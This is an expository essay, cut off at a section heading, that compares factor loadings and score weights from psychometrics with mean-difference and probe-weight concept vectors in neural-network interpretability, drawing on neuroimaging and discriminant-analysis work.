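# Factor loadings, score weights and what a concept vector in a neural network should be

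## Loadings, score weights and their counterparts in a network

Factor analysis is a statistical method that accounts for the correlations among many measured variables using a few unmeasured ones, called factors. Psychologists developed it for mental tests. If people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on reading and analogies, an analyst may suppose that one verbal ability affects all three results. Charles Spearman developed the single-factor case in 1904, and Louis Thurstone and others later extended it to several factors.

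Factor analysis produces two sets of numbers for every factor, loadings and score weights. A loading is the change in a test score that goes with a one-unit change in the factor. Score weights are used to estimate a person's value on the factor, by multiplying each of their test scores by its weight and adding up the products. Both sets contain one number per test, and in simple cases they look much alike, so people easily confuse them. In more complex cases, a test's loading and score weight can even have opposite signs.

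Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside neural networks. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and researchers search these lists for a vector that stands for a concept such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. Some want to use the vector to detect the concept, and others want to use it to change what the network does. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that researchers often use one vector for both purposes, although the direction that detects a concept best need not be the one that changes it best. Psychometricians, who work on the statistics of mental testing, have dealt with a version of this problem for about a century.

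### The common factor model

Steiger's *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* introduces the idea of a common factor with house fires. The number of fire trucks at a fire correlates with the damage in dollars because larger fires both bring more trucks and destroy more. Among fires of equal size, the correlation vanishes. A common factor is an unmeasured variable that accounts for the correlations among a whole set of measurements in the same way.

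Let h be the vector of one person's measurements and c the vector of that person's values on the factors, all taken as distances from their averages. The common factor model is

h = Fc + e

F is a table of coefficients with a row for each measurement and a column for each factor, and e holds whatever the factors leave over. The factors have variance 1 and correlations P. The leftovers have no correlation with the factors or with one another, so their covariance matrix U is diagonal: it has the *unique variances* of the measurements on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The covariance matrix of the measurements, Σ, then has to be

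Σ = FPF' + U

where F' is F with its rows and columns exchanged. Since U contributes only to the diagonal, the factors alone must reproduce every covariance between two different tests. An analyst can check whether m factors suffice without observing any of them, by looking for a U that leaves a matrix of rank m after subtraction. According to Steiger, Spearman found this "almost magical".

### Pattern, structure and score weights

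Three sets of coefficients come out of the model, and each belongs to a different question.

*Pattern coefficients* are the entries of F. They give the expected change in a test score when one factor rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, describe loadings this way, as regression coefficients that predict the observed score from the unobserved variable.

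*Structure coefficients* are the entries of FP. Each is the covariance of a test with a factor (the correlation, if the test has variance 1), including any contribution from other factors that correlate with that one. If the factors are uncorrelated, P is the identity matrix, so the pattern and structure coefficients are equal and "loading" can refer to either.

*Regression score weights*, the entries of Σ⁻¹FP, combine the tests into the best estimate of each factor. The formula comes from ordinary regression, which multiplies the inverse of the predictors' covariance matrix by the predictors' covariances with the target. Here the tests are the predictors, and their covariances with the factors are FP. Thurstone published the method in 1935. DiStefano, Zhu and Mîndrilă (2009), in *Understanding and Using Factor Scores*, contrast it with the cruder practice of adding up tests in proportion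 to their loadings. Regression also accounts for the correlations among the tests, so a test that mostly repeats the others gets little weight.

A made-up example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose verbal and spatial ability correlate 0.5, and two tests each have variance 1. The mixed test depends on both abilities, with a pattern coefficient of 0.5 for each. The spatial test depends only on spatial ability, with a coefficient of 0.8. The tests then correlate 0.6, and the coefficients for the *verbal* factor are as follows.

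| | Pattern | Structure | Score weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed test | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Spatial test | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.08 |

For the spatial test, the three numbers are zero, positive and negative, and all three are correct. The first is zero because verbal ability does not feed into the test. The second is positive because verbally able people tend to have higher spatial ability too, and so do better on the test. The third is negative because a high spatial score suggests that spatial ability contributed to the result on the mixed test, so someone estimating verbal ability should subtract a little for it.

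Even specialists mix up these coefficients. Odum (2011), in *Factor scores, structure and communality coefficients*, a primer for students, defines pattern coefficients as the weights that turn measured variables into factor scores, but then gives a regression formula that also includes an inverse correlation matrix. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/patternMatrix* describes pattern coefficients as adjusted for the other items, when they are adjusted for the other factors. The passage on factor scores in the Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, an otherwise careful textbook chapter, swaps the names "pattern" and "structure". A comment in the scoring software that the Personality Project distributes records a September 2017 correction to the program, which had been using pattern coefficients instead of structure coefficients to calculate how well the scores match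 the factors.

### Three tests and one factor

If three tests with variance 1 load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, so the correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The unique variance of each test is 1 minus its squared loading, which gives 0.36, 0.51 and 0.64. The loadings 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 also appear in a demonstration in the Personality Project's chapter.

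An analyst would work back from the correlations to the loadings. For the first test, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is the loading, 0.8.

Because U is diagonal, each weight in Σ⁻¹FP is the test's loading divided by its unique variance, then divided by a number common to all three tests. That number is 1 plus the sum of each squared loading divided by its test's unique variance. The sum is 0.64/0.36 + 0.49/0.51 + 0.36/0.64, or about 3.30, so the divisor is about 4.30.

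| Test | Loading | Unique variance | Loading ÷ unique variance | Score weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.22 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.37 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

The resulting score has a squared correlation of 0.77 with the factor. As Widaman and Revelle note, an estimated factor score is still only a weighted sum of indicators that contain error.

Loadings and weights put the tests in the same order, but the weights are further apart. The first test's loading is a third larger than the last test's, while its weight is more than twice as large. The order is always the same when there is one factor, the errors are uncorrelated and the tests are standardised to variance 1, because the weight of a test with loading a is then proportional to a/(1 − a²), which rises with a between −1 and 1.

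On raw scales, a test with a larger loading can have a smaller weight. For example, a test with a loading of 2 and a unique variance of 16 has less weight than one with a loading of 1 and a unique variance of 1, though the signs of the loadings and weights still agree. Among standardised tests, the weights can differ in order from the loadings only if there are several factors, as with the spatial test above, or if errors correlate across tests. These two conditions are closely related, since a factor that the analyst leaves out of F becomes part of e and makes the errors correlate.

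In the easy case, confusing loadings with weights makes little difference. Using the three loadings as weights gives a score that correlates 0.870 with the factor, compared with 0.876 for the correct weights and 0.863 for a simple sum of the three tests. That may be why the confusion has lasted so long, but the difference isn't necessarily small in harder cases. Oklahoma State University's *How are factor score estimates computed?* reports that early authors expected simple sums and regression-type scores to be practically interchangeable, but that a number of later studies found substantial differences.

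### From tests to activations

The factor model carries over to a neural network with inputs in place of people, the coordinates of an activation vector in place of tests, and concepts in place of factors. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). This list is the *activation vector*, h. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, use h at the last token of a text, after a layer slightly below the middle of the stack. Each text then gives one vector, just as each person gives one row of test scores.

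Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted factor models to activations. They divided the activation spaces of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, into as many as 32,000 regions and gave each region its own factor model with ten factors. They trained each such mixture on 100 million activation vectors. They read an activation's position on the factors using a formula that is algebraically the same as Thurstone's regression weights, and they move an activation by adding a combination of loadings.

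*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a different mapping, with whole language models in place of people and features of their behaviour in place of tests. It also computes loadings and score weights in separate steps. But its factors are traits on which models differ from one another, whereas a concept vector concerns differences between inputs inside one model.

The assumption that U is diagonal holds least well in a network. A network represents many concepts at once, and an analyst who studies one leaves the rest in e, where they affect thousands of coordinates together. Activations also lack a standard scale. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per coordinate among texts of the same class was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Networks therefore mostly fail to meet the conditions under which loadings and weights agree.

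### Directions for concepts

The idea that a concept corresponds to a vector is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) connects it with a 2013 finding about word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent single words. In that finding, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed direction stood for gender. The name caught on after 2022. The survey counted 612 papers that had used it by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025.

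Different writers use the hypothesis to mean different things. In its strong form, every feature that a network uses has its own direction. This is false in general, since language models represent the days of the week, for instance, in a circle. In its weak form, some features have their own direction, which is hard to refute. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists several meanings of "linear": a simple classifier can recover the concept from the activations, adding a vector to the activations shifts the output, and the activations are sums of concept directions. The equation h = Fc + e expresses the last meaning, with an error term added, and implies nothing about what later layers do with h. Lee and colleagues stress this difference between a representation containing a feature and the network using it, and they note that much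 of the literature conflates the two.

Researchers obtain concept vectors in a few standard ways.

In this report, a *probe* is a linear classifier trained to tell from h whether a concept is present. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, as a factor score does. In the classical version, Fisher's discriminant, the weights also have the same form as factor score weights, with the inverse of a covariance matrix multiplied by the difference between the class averages. Other training methods can give somewhat different weights.

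The *mean difference* is the average activation with the concept present minus the average with it absent. Calculating it requires no matrix inverse. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a concept that is either present or absent, regressing each coordinate on the concept gives the same vector up to scale. The mean difference is therefore the counterpart of a loading, or strictly of a structure coefficient, because other concepts are not held fixed. If the true statements in a sample are also longer than the false ones, the mean difference for truth will partly reflect statement length. Pahde and colleagues take their terms from neuroimaging, where a vector like the mean difference is called a "pattern" and a classifier's weights are called a "filter".

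*Steering* changes a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) classes it as a way of adapting a model without updating its parameters. The experimenter chooses the size of the vector, and a large one disturbs more than the intended concept. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare steering vectors only at equal side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions shift on unrelated text.

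A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that finds vectors without any labels for concepts. Researchers train it to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder weights compute how strongly each feature is present in h, and its decoder weights are the directions, which it adds up in those proportions. The dictionary is large because of *superposition*, the idea that networks hold more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives this account, and adds that sparse autoencoders often do worse than plain linear methods. The decoder directions resemble the loadings in factor analysis, and the encoder weights resemble the score weights. But factor analysts look for fewer factors than tests, while these dictionaries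 usually have many more features than h has coordinates.

| Psychometrics | Neuroimaging | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Trial or scan | Input text |
| Test | Sensor or voxel | Activation coordinate |
| Factor | Signal of interest | Concept |
| Loading (a) | Pattern | Mean difference |
| Score weight (w) | Filter | Probe weight |

### What the factor model leaves open

Even when a factor model fits the data perfectly, three things can remain undetermined, and Steiger complains that textbooks tend to omit at least one of them or hide it behind clichés. First, the unique variances may not be determined, because more than one U can fit the same Σ. This always happens with one factor behind two tests, or two factors behind four. Second, even when U is fixed, two or more factors can be replaced by linear combinations of them that fit equally well, which psychometricians call rotation.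 Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the space spanned by a region's loadings as meaningful and the individual loading vectors as a matter of convention. Third, even when U and F are both fixed, different sets of factor scores can satisfy the same model and data exactly (factor indeterminacy). In the three-test example, the data account for 77 percent of the factor's variance and leave 23 percent free. Oklahoma State University's *What is a factor score?* therefore uses the term "factor score estimate" for what software reports. Larger samples do not help, because all three problems remain even when Σ is known exactly.

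There are four possible views of the concept vector. On the first, it is a loading, the effect of a concept on the activations, and the mean difference is a natural way to find it. On the second, it is a score weight, because we should be able to use a concept vector to detect the concept, and a probe is then the better candidate. On the third, a concept needs two vectors, one for reading it and one for writing it, so there is no single concept vector. On the fourth, all three of these views are doubtful, because if the data do not determine the factor, they may not determine which concept either vector belongs to.

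## The view that a concept vector is a loading

People who look for a truthfulness vector in a language model usually want to know which activation coordinates change with truthfulness, in which direction and by how much. A loading vector contains this information, but the weights of an accurate probe may not. Neuroimaging researchers met this problem early because many of them interpreted classifier weights as maps of the brain.

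Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against reading score weights as loadings. They give the example of a surgeon who has to remove brain tissue without damaging a certain function. A classifier trained on recordings from many sensors may detect very accurately whether the patient is using that function. But sensors with large weights may pick up none of the relevant activity, and sensors with small weights may pick up a lot of it. A surgeon who went by the weights could therefore cut in the wrong place, and needs the loadings instead. Score weights are enough for an engineer building a device for communicating with paralysed patients, because the device only needs to be accurate.

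### Large weights without any signal

The simplest example in the neuroimaging paper has two measurement channels:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Here s is the signal of interest and d is a distractor, such as the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first gives s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1), which are equal in size even though x₂ does not depend on s. The loading vector is (1, 0), because a one-unit rise in s raises x₁ by one unit and does not change x₂. The second channel helps only because it measures d, which must be subtracted from x₁. Similarly, a coordinate in a language model that responds only to the length of a statement could have a large weight in a truth probe if length also affects the coordinates that respond to truth.

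In a second example, Haufe and colleagues compare two experimental conditions. The channel averages are (1.5, 0) in one and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so x₂ has the same average in both. Within each condition, x₁ has variance 1.02, x₂ has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. Fisher's discriminant, the best possible classifier for such data, multiplies the inverse of the within-condition covariance matrix by the difference between the averages, (3, 0).

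The determinant of the covariance matrix is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so the first column of the inverse is (0.15, 0.30)/0.063. Three times that column is about (7.1, 14.3), which is proportional to (1, 2). The second channel therefore has twice the weight of the first, even though only the first has any information about the condition.

The reason is that the two channels correlate −0.77 within a condition, so x₂ indicates how far noise has pushed x₁ up or down. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42 and leaves the gap between the two conditions at 3, so the correlation with the condition rises from 0.83 to 0.92.

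Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix recovers the true loading, (1, 0), up to a scale factor. For x₁ the product is 1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42, and for x₂ it is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.

With other noise, the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. Haufe and colleagues point out that the best weights can be zero for most of the channels that carry the signal, or have the opposite sign to the signal's real effect.

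### The conversion formula

The multiplication by the covariance matrix works in general. Let W hold one or more weight vectors as its columns, and let ŝ = W'h be the scores that they produce, with everything measured from its average. The task is to find a matrix A for which

h = Aŝ + ε

where the leftover ε has no correlation with the scores. Multiplying both sides by ŝ' and averaging over all inputs removes the term with ε. On the left, the average of hŝ' is ΣW, because ŝ' is h'W. On the right, the average of ŝŝ' is W'ΣW. So ΣW = A(W'ΣW), and

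A = ΣW(W'ΣW)⁻¹

The inverse of W'ΣW exists as long as no score is a linear combination of the others. With a single weight vector, W'ΣW is a number, so the loading is proportional to Σw.

The derivation assumes only that ε and the scores are uncorrelated. This always holds, because A contains the coefficients from an ordinary regression of h on ŝ, whose residuals are uncorrelated with the predictors. Every W therefore has exactly one such A, however bad the weights are. But A describes how the *score* appears in the activations, and the score may be a poor measure of the concept. In the first example, suppose that s and d have equal variance and that someone estimates s with the weights (1, 0), ignoring x₂. The formula then gives (1, 0.5), with a loading on x₂ because the score still contains the distractor d. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting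 its converted weights.

Psychometricians had the same formula 37 years earlier. Schönemann and Steiger (1976) developed a "regression component" model, in which each component is a weighted sum of the measured variables and the pattern consists of the regression weights for predicting the variables from the components. Steiger later wrote the pattern as F = ΣB(B'ΣB)⁻¹, where B contains the defining weights. Replacing B with W and F with A gives the neuroimaging paper's formula. That paper credits a 2005 proposal by Parra and colleagues, who reached the same result by least squares while studying electrical recordings from the scalp. It doesn't cite the psychometric work.

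In the psychometric version, a component is a sum of measured variables, so the data determine it completely, unlike a common factor. But the residuals of a component model can't be uncorrelated with one another. Applied to the weights 0.52, 0.32 and 0.22 from the three-test example, the formula gives 1.04, 0.91 and 0.78. These are the original loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, each divided by 0.77, so their direction is exactly right. They are larger because the estimated score varies less than the factor does, so one unit of the score goes with a bigger change in each test.

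### Why a binary concept gives the mean difference

For a concept that is either present or absent, Fisher's discriminant has the weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the concept. (The full covariance matrix and the within-class one give the same direction here.) Multiplying by Σ converts the best linear probe into a loading, and the result is the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋.

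Regressing each coordinate of h on the concept, as Pahde and colleagues do, also gives the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋. If the concept is coded as 1 or 0 and p is the share of inputs that have it, the covariance of h with the concept is p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋) and the variance of the concept is p(1 − p). The regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance.

It is therefore unnecessary to train a probe and convert its weights to get the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues concede that for classifiers of this kind, the converted weights only compare the classes one channel at a time. The statistician Alvin Rencher makes the same complaint about structure correlations. For probes with other training objectives, the converted vector only approximates the mean difference. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty λ on large weights, and its converted vector is proportional to Σ(Σ +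 λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where I is the identity matrix. As the penalty grows, this approaches the direction of Σ(μ₊ − μ₋), which is tilted towards the directions in which the data vary most. Interpretability researchers usually penalise their probes, so the plain mean difference is often both a safer estimate and quicker to compute.

### Simulated and recorded brain signals

To see how much this matters with many channels, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors in an eight-by-eight grid. The signal appeared in patches in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The mixture was 10 percent signal, 60 percent distractor and 30 percent noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements, each with a new random covariance matrix for the noise. They then trained logistic regression classifiers, with and without penalties on the weights,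 and correlated several vectors with the true signal pattern.

| Vector | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Classifier weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Classifier weights, penalty favouring zeros | 0.65 |
| Classifier weights, penalty on squared size | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each sensor with the class | 0.87 |
| Converted weights, all versions | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each sensor with the class | 0.96 to 0.99 |

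All the classifiers had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was only the distractor signal. Those weights were much the same in every repetition, so a significance test would have found them significant. Penalties that set many weights to zero didn't solve the problem either, because a few sensors can be enough to extract a signal that is spread over many, and extracting a signal that is present in only a few sensors can require weights on many.

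The difference between covariance and correlation also matters for networks. Correlation divides by each sensor's total variation, so it was much lower in the upper left corner, where the distractor was strong, than in the lower left, although the signal was equally strong in both. Similarly, a researcher who ranks neurons by their correlation with a concept can overlook neurons that respond strongly to the concept but also vary a lot for other reasons.

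A simulation like this is limited as an argument for loadings because the loading vector was the target that every candidate had to match. A recording from a real person gives a more independent test. The person sat in a parked car with closed eyes for five minutes, wearing 59 electrodes, and the team extracted the five strongest components of the brain's resting rhythm. Physics determines the pattern that a single source of current in the brain produces on the scalp. For each converted vector, the pattern from one such source matched almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. For the raw weights, the best matches reached only 0.27 to 0.56, and the matching sources were all at the very surface of the brain. According to Haufe and colleagues, these sources would have been placed in the skull or the skin if the search had extended that far.

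Loadings also change less from one dataset to another. Score weights depend on the noise, and the team often got considerably different weights from recordings of the same person in the same session, while the loadings stayed fairly stable. If the noise changes, one can compute new weights from the loading vector as Σ⁻¹a, using the new Σ. On this view, the loading belongs to the concept and the network, and one derives score weights from it for a particular set of inputs.

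### Concept vectors in image classifiers

Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues brought the distinction between signal and distractor into deep learning in 2017 to explain a network's individual predictions. The group included Sven Dähne, who had worked on the neuroimaging paper, and Been Kim, who soon afterwards led the work that introduced *concept activation vectors*. These are directions in a network's activation space that point from inputs without a concept to inputs with it. Most people who compute them use the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues proposed using the mean difference instead, and called the results pattern-based concept activation vectors.

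One argument for this view is based on units and needs no experiment. Multiplying one coordinate of the activations by 1,000 multiplies both the concept's real effect on that coordinate and the corresponding entry of the mean difference by 1,000. The corresponding entry in an unpenalised logistic probe is divided by 1,000, which keeps the probe's output the same. A loading is in units of activation and a score weight is in units of one over activation, so only a loading has the right units to be added to an activation vector.

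The team trained three image networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0) on data with planted concepts. They added a timestamp to 1 percent of the melanoma pictures in a skin image dataset and brightened 20 percent of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also used artificial pictures of birds in which a single body part defined each of ten species. Because they could produce the same picture with and without a concept, they could subtract one activation vector from the other and treat the difference as the concept's true direction.

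In every convolutional layer of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the mean difference was closer to this true direction than the classifier weights were, but the classifier weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. If a concept is planted at random, the mean difference estimates the average of those paired subtractions. The first result therefore shows that the mean difference is a good estimate of a loading, but not that a concept vector should be a loading.

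Tests of the vectors' usefulness give stronger evidence. One measures sensitivity, which is whether moving the activations along a concept vector raises or lowers the network's output for a class. For the birds, the network has to depend on the defining body part because nothing else identifies the species, so the standard sensitivity score should take its most extreme value. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, it did so with mean differences but not with classifier weights. On ResNet18, all the vectors did equally well. In a two-dimensional toy case where the model ignored the concept, the mean difference gave a sensitivity of zero whatever the distractor's angle, while the result from the classifier weights depended on that angle.

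In another test, Pahde and colleagues tried to stop the networks from relying on the planted concepts by training each one further with a penalty on sensitivity along the concept vector. They then measured each network's accuracy on test pictures that all contained the artifact, and how much of the evidence for its decisions lay in the artifact's part of the picture.

| Measure | Before | Best of four probes | Mean difference |
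|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on timestamp, VGG16 (lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Evidence on real band-aids, VGG16 (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy with timestamps, ResNet18 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy with timestamps, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy with brightened X-rays, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy with brightened X-rays, ResNet18 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

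The mean difference usually did better than the probes, sometimes by a lot. But it lowered ResNet18's accuracy on skin images without timestamps from 0.84 to 0.76, whereas no probe pushed it below 0.82. It also did worse than the best probe on the brightened X-rays with ResNet18. Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals correlated with the artifact's direction there, so the penalty suppressed them too.

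### Correlated concepts

That suspicion points to the main objection to the mean difference. Suppose that two concepts affect the activations independently:

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + e

If both concepts have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the covariance of h with the first concept is a₁ + ρa₂. This is the structure coefficient, whereas the pattern coefficient is a₁.

If a₁ and a₂ are orthogonal and equally long, and ρ is 0.5, the mean difference for the first concept is proportional to a₁ + 0.5a₂. Its cosine with the true loading, a₁, is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. If each concept is present in half the inputs, a correlation of 0.5 means that the second is present in 75 percent of the inputs that have the first and in 25 percent of those that don't, which is not unusual in natural text.

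Even with a cosine of 0.89, the errors add up when one compares concepts. The mean difference for the second concept is proportional to (0.5, 1), and its cosine with the first concept's mean difference is 0.8, so two concepts whose real effects have nothing in common look like near-synonyms. The error also grows with the other concept's strength. If a₂ is three times as long as a₁, the mean difference for the first concept is proportional to (1, 1.5). Its cosine with a₁ drops to 0.55, and it points more towards the second concept than the first. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove these errors.

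*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Erogullari and colleagues found in photographs of celebrities. Beards and neckties appeared almost only in pictures of men, and their concept vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. When the researchers moved an image generator along the necktie vector, it also added facial hair such as moustaches.

Psychometricians know this as the problem of correlated factors. In a doctoral thesis on interpreting such factors, Wu (2008) shows that a structure coefficient can be entirely spurious. When a model fixes a test's pattern coefficient at zero, the structure coefficient consists only of what comes through the other factors, as with the spatial test and verbal ability in the earlier example. Wu doesn't think pattern coefficients are enough on their own either, and recommends a measure that multiplies the pattern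 and structure coefficients.

If the analyst applies the conversion formula to one probe at a time, it gives the mean difference again, so it doesn't protect the analyst. Haufe and colleagues accept this, but argue that a loading vector can mislead only by including channels that really do vary with the concept, through some correlated process, while score weights can also be large at channels that have no statistical connection with the concept. They have a fair point that the second error is worse. But that wouldn't help the surgeon much if two brain functions tended to be active together and only one of them was worth saving.

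### Regressing on all the concepts at once

A better reply is to compute pattern coefficients. Instead of comparing averages for one concept, the analyst regresses each activation coordinate on all the labelled concepts together. In the notation of the factor model, the covariances of h with the concepts are FP, and regression multiplies them by P⁻¹, which leaves F. In the two-concept example, with m₁ and m₂ for the two mean differences, the calculation is

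a₁ = (m₁ − 0.5m₂)/0.75

The subtraction removes all of the second vector's contribution to the first. An experimenter can get the same result by choosing inputs in which the second concept is equally common whether or not the first is present.

A concept vector can still be a loading if it is estimated by regressing activations on several concepts together, but this is less convenient than taking a mean difference because the analyst also needs labels for the other concepts. If two concepts nearly always occur together, few inputs distinguish them, and the variance of the estimates grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the concepts. The variance is a third higher at a correlation of 0.5 and about ten times as high at 0.95. The analyst also has to decide what to hold fixed, which affects what the vector means. For example, if the number of words of praise is held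 fixed, a vector for positive sentiment represents only the sentiment that those words don't account for, which may not be what anyone means by sentiment.

Rane and colleagues built a related method, ICON, for checking whether medical image networks rely on shortcuts. It also treats all the labelled concepts jointly with the outcome that the network predicts. ICON finds the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activations that have the largest covariance, removes both from the data, and repeats this until a new pair adds less than 1 percent. For each pair, it then divides the explained variance among the original concepts. Where concepts overlap, it assigns the shared part to the one with the largest weight in the pair. The output is the percentage of a layer's variance that is assigned to each concept, plus the percentage assigned to none.

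They tested it on 90 small networks trained on artificial images. Of 100 concepts, only 15 affected the images. As the correlation between irrelevant concepts and relevant ones rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times. With ICON it grew by a factor of 1.2 at most. The correlation had just as little effect on two measures based on ordinary joint regression, which supports the reply to the objection. But with 500 images and 30 concepts, these measures were noisy, and even at a correlation of zero they assigned irrelevant concepts 3 to 7 times as much importance as ICON did. One of them needed about 5,000 images to become as accurate as ICON in the second-to-last layer.

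The mean difference itself did badly in a test on skin images. Rane and colleagues, who include Pahde and two of his earlier coauthors, tested a network that had learned to rely on a planted microscope-lens artifact, using images that also contained timestamps. The network's training images had no timestamps, so the correct importance of timestamps in its last layers was zero. Sensitivity scores based on the mean difference gave timestamps about 9 percent of the total, while ICON gave them less than 1 percent.

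However, ICON doesn't produce a loading vector for each concept. Its directions correspond to mixtures of concepts, and its percentages depend on a convention, because the data don't determine which of two overlapping concepts should get their shared variance. A weak concept that affects the activations will lose that variance to a stronger concept that correlates with it.

The percentages also show how incomplete a list of concepts can be. In the skin-cancer networks, nine artifacts and nine diagnoses together left about 80 percent or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer examined. Some of that variance may come from the same concepts encoded nonlinearly, which a linear method misses. The rest comes from unlabelled concepts, and any that correlate with a labelled concept still distort that concept's loading vector.

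## The view that a concept vector is a score weight

A monitor that checks a language model for deception turns each activation vector h into one number and raises an alarm when the number is high. The number is a weighted sum of the activations, z = w'h, so anyone who knows the weights w knows what the monitor computes. On this view, a concept vector is the set of weights used to compute the concept, and a loading vector only describes which activations tend to accompany it.

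Statisticians have had the same debate about *discriminant functions*, which are weighted sums of variables that separate groups of cases. A probe similarly separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it. In *Methods of Multivariate Analysis*, Rencher (2002) interprets discriminant functions by their weights, including the signs. For example, 0.8y₁ − 0.9y₂ + 0.5y₃ depends on the difference between y₁ and y₂, while 0.8y₁ + 0.9y₂ + 0.5y₃ depends on their sum. Raw weights depend on the variables' units, so an analyst has to multiply each weight by its variable's standard deviation before comparing their sizes.

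### What structure correlations leave out

Many textbooks instead recommend correlating each variable with the discriminant function and interpreting the correlations, which are called structure coefficients. Rencher (1988), in *On the Use of Correlations to Interpret Canonical Functions*, objects that they "merely reproduce univariate statistic values", meaning the results of testing each variable separately.

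With two groups, the proof is short. Let S be the covariance matrix within the groups, d the difference between the group averages, and w = S⁻¹d the weights. The covariances of the variables with the function are then Sw = d, by the same cancellation that turned a Fisher probe into the mean difference. Since S drops out, so does everything about how the variables relate to one another. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation for variable j:

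rⱼ = dⱼ/(sⱼD), where D = √(d'S⁻¹d)

Here sⱼ is the standard deviation of variable j, and D is that of the function. The usual t statistic for variable j is dⱼ/sⱼ times a number that depends only on the group sizes. Since D is the same for every variable, the correlations are proportional to the t statistics.

Rencher's textbook has an example with 12 samples of steel, five rolled at one temperature and seven at another. The second group's average yield point is 2.6 units higher than the first's, and its average strength is 2.2 units lower. Neither difference is significant (t = −1.58 and 1.48). But within each group the two measurements correlate about 0.8, so a sample that is strong for its yield point probably comes from the first group. The discriminant function, −1.633 times the yield point plus 1.820 times the strength, ranges from 52.2 to 59.3 in the first group and from 40.4 to 48.6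 in the second, with no overlap. The structure correlations are only about −0.3 and 0.3, so a reader who looked only at them would think the function was almost unrelated to the two measurements it is computed from.

Another of his examples uses six head measurements from 30 high school football players, 30 college players and 30 people who didn't play. With three groups there are two discriminant functions, but the first accounts for 94 percent of the separation. In the table, F measures how well a variable separates the groups by itself, and the weights come from the first function, adjusted for units.

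| Measurement | F by itself | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Eye to top of head | 58.2 | 0.719 |
| Ear to top of head | 22.4 | 0.397 |
| Circumference | 6.2 | 0.007 |
| Jaw width | 4.5 | 0.508 |
| Head width | 2.6 | −0.621 |
| Front to back | 1.7 | 0.005 |

Head width has the second-largest weight, although it doesn't separate the groups significantly by itself. Circumference does separate them significantly by itself, but it has almost no weight because the other measurements already contain its information. Rencher calculates an F of 11.2 for adding head width to the eye, ear and jaw measurements, and an F of 0.003 for then adding circumference.

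Rencher argues that a variable's weight should change when the analyst adds or drops other variables, because its contribution depends on which others are available. People who prefer structure correlations object to this change. Rencher writes that "there is no middle ground between the univariate and multivariate realms", and to him the fact that structure correlations stay the same only proves that they ignore the other variables.

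Rencher's algebra is correct, but it doesn't make the correlations useless. How truth affects a particular activation coordinate is a question about one variable, so the other coordinates don't matter to the answer. His argument does work against using loadings to explain how a detector works.

### Choosing items for a score

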